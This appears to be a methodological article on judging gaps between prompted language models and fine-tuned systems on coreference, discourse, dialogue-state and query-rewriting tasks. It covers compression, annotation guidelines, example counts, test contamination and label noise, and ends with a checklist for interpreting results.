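The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and GPT-3.5 have almost the same Winograd accuracy, but GPT-3.5's coreference score is nearly twice as high. Testing only on Winograd schemas would have made the two models look about equal.

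The five smallest models scored between 8 and 13 on MUC, 52 and 54 on B-cubed, and 29 and 33 on CEAF. A system that links nothing has a similar profile, with 0 on MUC and much higher values on the other two, provided that the scorer counts singletons. Zhu and colleagues don't make this comparison, so it is an inference, but they did find that these models created too many clusters, including clusters of one mention. An average of about 32 may therefore reflect almost no coreference resolution. Zhu and colleagues blame a weak grasp of long-range context, but a model that was simply biased towards the option "no antecedent" would produce the same scores.

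On dialogue state, GPT-3.5 came within 7 points of the fine-tuned system. Most of the models' errors there were missed slots or wrong values.

The ranking of the models on query rewriting depends on the measure and on model size. LLaMA 30B had higher BLEU scores than GPT-3.5 on four of the five datasets, but GPT-3.5 had higher ROUGE scores on four. At about 7 billion parameters, OPT had higher BLEU scores than LLaMA on all five datasets, partly because LLaMA often rewrote an earlier question in the conversation instead of the last one. At 30 billion, LLaMA was ahead on all five.

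### What compression costs

Developers compress models to run them on cheaper hardware. LLaMA's weights are normally 16-bit numbers, which can take about 65,000 values, while a 3-bit number can take only eight. Zhu and colleagues tested GPTQ, which rounds a trained model's weights to 3 bits and adjusts the weights it hasn't yet rounded to offset the error. This shrinks the 30-billion-parameter model from about 60 gigabytes to about 11, slightly less than the uncompressed 7-billion-parameter model needs.

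| | 7B, full | 30B, 3 bits | 30B, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 86.8 | 87.2 | 89.0 |
| OntoNotes coreference | 31.7 | 39.7 | 43.8 |
| MultiWOZ dialogue state | 32.3 | 42.0 | 42.2 |
| Implicit discourse relations | 17.2 | 31.3 | 39.8 |
| MuDoCo query rewriting, BLEU | 41.1 | 59.2 | 66.5 |
| CANARD query rewriting, BLEU | 21.3 | 45.1 | 47.2 |
| Rewrites that repeat the question | 469 | 458 | 297 |
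| Rewrites that answer the question | 303 | 154 | 106 |

The larger model, once compressed, beat the full 7-billion-parameter model on every test, so it was the better choice at equal memory. But compression barely lowered its score on dialogue state and lowered it by more than 8 points on discourse relations. Earlier studies had found little loss on general-knowledge benchmarks such as MMLU. Developers can't infer the loss on one task from the loss on another, so they should test the version that users will get.

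It is unclear how much compression lowered performance on GECOR, because Zhu and colleagues give two BLEU scores for the full 30-billion-parameter model, 73.80 in their main results and 83.36 in the compression study. Compression lowered the score by 3 points if the first is right and by 13 if the second is. The second would also put the prompted model ahead of the fine-tuned one, which scored 82.56. A third table, which compares LLaMA with OPT, repeats the 73.80 figure, so it is probably correct.

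The last two rows of the table count the two rewriting errors described earlier, copying the question unchanged ("when was the line published") and answering it ("1947"). Zhu and colleagues conclude that compression mainly damages a model's use of context and spares its understanding of the instruction. However, their totals of 232 answered questions for the 7-billion model and 125 for the compressed 30-billion model leave out MuDoCo, one of the five datasets, while the total of 106 for the full 30-billion model includes it. With MuDoCo included for every model, compression raised the number of repeated questions by 54% and the number of answered ones by 45%. The two increases are too close to show that compression spares instruction-following.

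### Learning the annotators' rules

A fine-tuned system learns from thousands of examples of what a particular group of annotators marked. To measure how much this matters, Porada trained the same coreference system, LingMess, on three corpora. Trained annotators labeled OntoNotes and PreCo, a collection of English exam texts. Players of an online game produced the training labels for the third, Phrase Detectives. The table gives CoNLL F1.

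| Trained on | Tested on OntoNotes | Tested on PreCo | Tested on Phrase Detectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 80.9 | 64.5 | 70.8 |
| PreCo | 55.4 | 77.1 | 60.9 |
| Phrase Detectives | 43.3 | 50.8 | 44.3 |

The version trained on PreCo scores 77.1 on PreCo and 55.4 on OntoNotes, slightly below GPT-3.5's 58.4, although GPT-3.5 was given the gold mentions and tested on only a tenth of the test set. The PreCo version can resolve coreference, but it loses points on OntoNotes partly because the genre changes and partly because the two corpora have different annotation rules. For example, PreCo's annotators link "he" and "the teacher" in "He is the teacher", but OntoNotes annotators don't. The PreCo version marked 1,158 such pairs in the OntoNotes test set, where the gold annotation contains almost none.

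Porada separates the effect of the rules by scoring each type of mention separately. On OntoNotes, the version trained on PreCo trails the one trained on OntoNotes by 27 points of B-cubed overall. The gap is 40 points for generic phrases such as "a dairy farm" and 57 for names that modify another noun, such as "Taiwan" in "Taiwan authorities". A builder can score a prompted model the same way. If the gap is concentrated in the types that the guidelines treat unusually, the rules probably explain much of it.

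Novák and colleagues suspected the same cause in the 2025 CRAC competition. CorPipe had similar precision and recall, while the other systems, including the language models, had much higher precision than recall. The organisers took this as a sign that CorPipe followed the annotation guidelines in the data more closely. They warned against concluding that language models are a dead end for coreference. Chatbots seem to handle it well in everyday use, and CorPipe's developers had spent years tuning it to these corpora.

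One remedy is to put the annotation guidelines in the prompt. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) has a model annotate development texts according to human guidelines, then revises the guidelines based on a comparison with gold annotations. The same paper cites a study that found it hard to turn complex specialist rules into model behaviour, and the prompted Claude Haiku entry at CRAC scored below the baseline even though its prompt described the rules in detail. If adding guidelines closes the gap with a fine-tuned system, the annotation rules caused it, but they may still be the cause if the gap remains, because a model can fail to apply rules it has been given.

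### How many examples

Worked examples convey rules that are hard to put into words, and current models can read hundreds of them at once. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, gave seven models up to 500 examples of named entity recognition (marking names of people, places and so on) and compared them with a BERT model fine-tuned on the full training set. With hundreds of examples, the prompted models matched or beat BERT in nearly every case. With the examples most similar to each test sentence, scores stopped rising at about 100 examples. With random examples, scores rose more slowly but almost caught up at 500. Choosing similar examples requires a large labelled collection, so only random selection saves much annotation.

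In a second experiment, a prompted model used 100 human-labelled sentences as examples to annotate 2,000 more, then rechecked the annotations it was least confident about. Direct prompting with the same 100 examples averaged 79.4, and a BERT model trained on the annotations scored more than 5 points higher. Since the small BERT model learned from the large model's annotations, a fine-tuned system can outscore a prompted one without having any ability that the prompted one lacks.

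Other tasks need fewer examples. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested five small models on judging whether one sentence follows from another. A few representative examples worked as well as or better than larger sets, though this varied by model and dataset. A model has to learn only two or three labels for this task, whereas annotating names or coreference requires many small decisions about where a phrase begins and which phrases count.

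Neither study tested links between sentences. The closest evidence on coreference is Gemini 2.5 Pro's entry at CRAC 2025. Its average score was close to that of the best fine-tuned language model, a Gemma. In the scores that Novák and colleagues report for each corpus, Gemini did better than Gemma on the twelve corpora without zero mentions (an average of 67 to 61) but worse on the ten with them (55 to 65). Gemini's recall on zero mentions was only 23% and 25% in the two Hungarian corpora. Omitted pronouns may be hard for it, or the examples it was given may not have shown where the annotators place them. The second explanation is plausible because Novák and colleagues found in the 2026 competition that annotation guidelines strongly affect scores on zero mentions.

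A builder can check whether examples teach the annotation rules or only the answer format by running the test twice with the same number of examples, once from the test corpus and once from a corpus with different rules. Both sets teach the format, so any extra gain from the first set comes from the test corpus itself.

### Choosing the prompt on the test items

Suppose five prompts would each get 60% of items right in the long run. On a 200-item test, each score would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If these chance errors were independent, the best of the five scores would be about 4 points too high on average, or about 1.3 points with 2,000 items. Prompts tested on the same items tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual overestimate is smaller.

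For each task, Zhu and colleagues reported results with the best of several prompt wordings and the best number of examples, and they don't mention choosing these on separate items. If they used the test items, that could only have raised the prompted models' scores, so it can't explain why those models scored lower than the fine-tuned ones. They repeated more than ten of their experiments and found little variation, but repeated runs don't show whether this selection raised the scores.

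Trying too few prompts can make a model look worse than it is. Dikaios and colleagues found that the label of a single worked example significantly changed the results of most models, and that an "entailment" example worked best. A researcher who happened to choose another label would have underestimated those models. A builder should therefore try a fixed number of prompts on development items, run the best one once on the test, and do a similar search over the fine-tuned system's training settings.

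### Test items in the pretraining data

A prompted model may have read the test, with or without the answers, during pretraining. This exposure more easily explains a prompted model's win than its loss. Up to 30% of the Winograd test items may be in the training data of models such as Llama, but almost none of Winogrande's. Porada also reports estimates close to zero for OntoNotes, OntoGUM, GAP and KnowRef, and the owners of ARRAU don't distribute it publicly.

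Leakage on that scale can't account for all of LLaMA's success on the schemas. Its best score was 89.4%. If it memorised 30% of the items and got them all right, it must still have solved (89.4 − 30)/70, or 85%, of the rest, where guessing gives 50%. This assumes a memorised schema doesn't help with any others, which isn't quite true because schemas come in pairs.

The many-example results need the same caution, because the four datasets on which prompted models caught up with BERT date from 2017 or earlier. Zhang and colleagues ran their second experiment on a collection with only 100 or 200 labelled examples per domain, partly to reduce this risk.

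Few developers publish their pretraining data, so searching it for test items is rarely possible. A test builder can instead write new items of the same kind and run the prompted and fine-tuned systems on both sets. Suppose the prompted model scores 88% on the old items and 79% on the new ones, while a fine-tuned system that has never seen either set scores 75% on both. The new items are then about as hard as the old ones, and leakage is the most likely cause of the 9-point drop. If both systems drop by 9 points, the new items are harder.

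### Errors in the gold labels

Random labelling errors make the gap between two systems look smaller. If annotators mislabel 10% of items at random on a test with four labels, a prompted model that is truly right 70% of the time scores 64% and a fine-tuned model that is right 80% of the time scores 73%, so the 10-point gap shrinks to about 9.

Consistent labeling errors widen the gap between the two systems' scores, because the fine-tuned system learns to repeat them while the prompted model loses a point each time it gives the correct answer instead. A blind comparison of the disputed answers, like the one suggested for dialogue states, shows how many of the prompted model's answers were marked wrong but would be acceptable to a reader.

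Some disagreements aren't errors. *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD* (2026) presents data on how people's labels for coreference and discourse relations vary. If each item has labels from several people, a scorer can accept any answer that a reasonable share of them chose.

Noisy labels can also hurt a fine-tuned system. In Porada's experiment, LingMess scored only 44.3 on the Phrase Detectives test set when trained on that corpus, but 70.8 when trained on OntoNotes. Experts annotated the test set, while game players labeled the training data. The players' labels may have been too inconsistent to learn from, although Porada doesn't test this explanation. A fine-tuned score is not always a good estimate of what is achievable.

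### Age, size and information

On coreference in OntoNotes with gold mentions, GPT-4 scored 88.4 when it tagged the text in Le and Ritter's experiment, 30 points above GPT-3.5's multiple-choice score. The format and the sample of documents also differed, so the gain isn't all due to the newer model. The strongest prompted models in the comparisons on annotated corpora described here, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini, are from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Anyone who wants to quote an old gap between prompted and fine-tuned systems as a fact about language models should first rerun the prompted system with a current model.

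Differences in model size can also distort comparisons between fine-tuned systems. C2F, a coreference system from 2018, scored 76.9 on OntoNotes when built on BERT, and LingMess, from 2023, scored 81.4 when built on a newer language model, Longformer. When Porada gave both the same underlying language model and the same search over training settings, the difference shrank to half a point on the development texts, 81.2 against 81.7, so most of the apparent progress had come from the language model. Link-Append, which generates its annotations as text, scored 66.5 with 1.2 billion parameters, far below LingMess, but 83.3 on the test set with 13 billion. By contrast, Li and Carenini note that on temporal relations, most of the fine-tuned systems that beat their reasoning models use much smaller models, such as BERT.

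The systems may also have different information. GPT-3.5 received the gold mentions, whereas SpanBERT had to find them, so the gap of 18 points understates SpanBERT's lead. But SpanBERT learned from about 2,800 annotated documents or parts of documents, whereas GPT-3.5's prompt contained at most one. The cleanest design is to prompt a model, fine-tune a copy of it, and give both the same input at test time. Any remaining difference must then come from the training or the prompt.

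### Errors on different items

Two systems with different average scores may fail on different items. Porada tested this by combining Maverick, the fine-tuned coreference system, with a prompted Llama 3.1 model. He used Maverick's answer if Maverick linked the pronoun to an entity with more than two mentions, and Llama's otherwise.

| Test set | Maverick | Llama 3.1 70B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
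| OntoGUM | 90% | 84% | 90% |
| PreCo | 94% | 88% | 95% |
| Winograd schemas | 71% | 82% | 84% |

Llama and Maverick combined do at least as well as the better system on all three sets, so Llama gets some pronouns right that Maverick gets wrong, mostly ones that refer to rarely mentioned people and things. A builder can cross-tabulate the two systems' answers before drawing conclusions from the averages, and read by hand the items that only the fine-tuned system gets right.

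### Deciding what a gap shows

1. Score a trivial system, such as one that links nothing or always chooses the commonest label. If the prompted model is close to it, read the replies, because the model may not have attempted the task.
2. Give both systems the same information and, if possible, use the same underlying model.
3. Add the guidelines to the prompt, then increasing numbers of examples from the test corpus, and record how the gap changes.
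4. Test both systems on a second corpus with different annotation rules.
5. Pick items that need the context and on which several readers agree without having seen the guidelines. Ask about them in ordinary words and in at least two formats.
6. Write new items of the same kind and repeat step 5 with a current model.

| Result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| The gap is wide on the corpus's labels but narrow on the items from step 5 | The model does not follow this annotation scheme |
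| The gap closes with guidelines or more examples | The model can apply the scheme once it has seen it |
| The fine-tuned system loses its lead on the second corpus | Its advantage was mostly knowledge of its training corpus |
| The prompted model fails the items from steps 5 and 6 in every format, with and without examples | The model lacks the ability, at least when prompted |
| A fine-tuned copy of the same model passes those items | The model could learn the ability, or had it and didn't use it |

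Only the fourth result supports the conclusion that the model lacks the ability, and it does not depend on a fine-tuned system. A fine-tuned system's score shows that it can predict the gold labels, but the readers in step 5 are needed to show that an item's answer follows from the text.

None of the gaps that Zhu and colleagues report meets this standard. GPT-3.5's coreference score reflects both linking errors and a format in which one wrong answer can merge whole clusters. The discourse scores depend on class labels whose boundaries annotators learn through long training. The repeated questions in query rewriting come closest, since any reader can see that "when was the line published" doesn't identify the line. Even there, a builder would have to ask the model directly which line the user means. If it answers "the Radcliffe Line", it had resolved the reference correctly and the error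 was in what it included in the rewrite.
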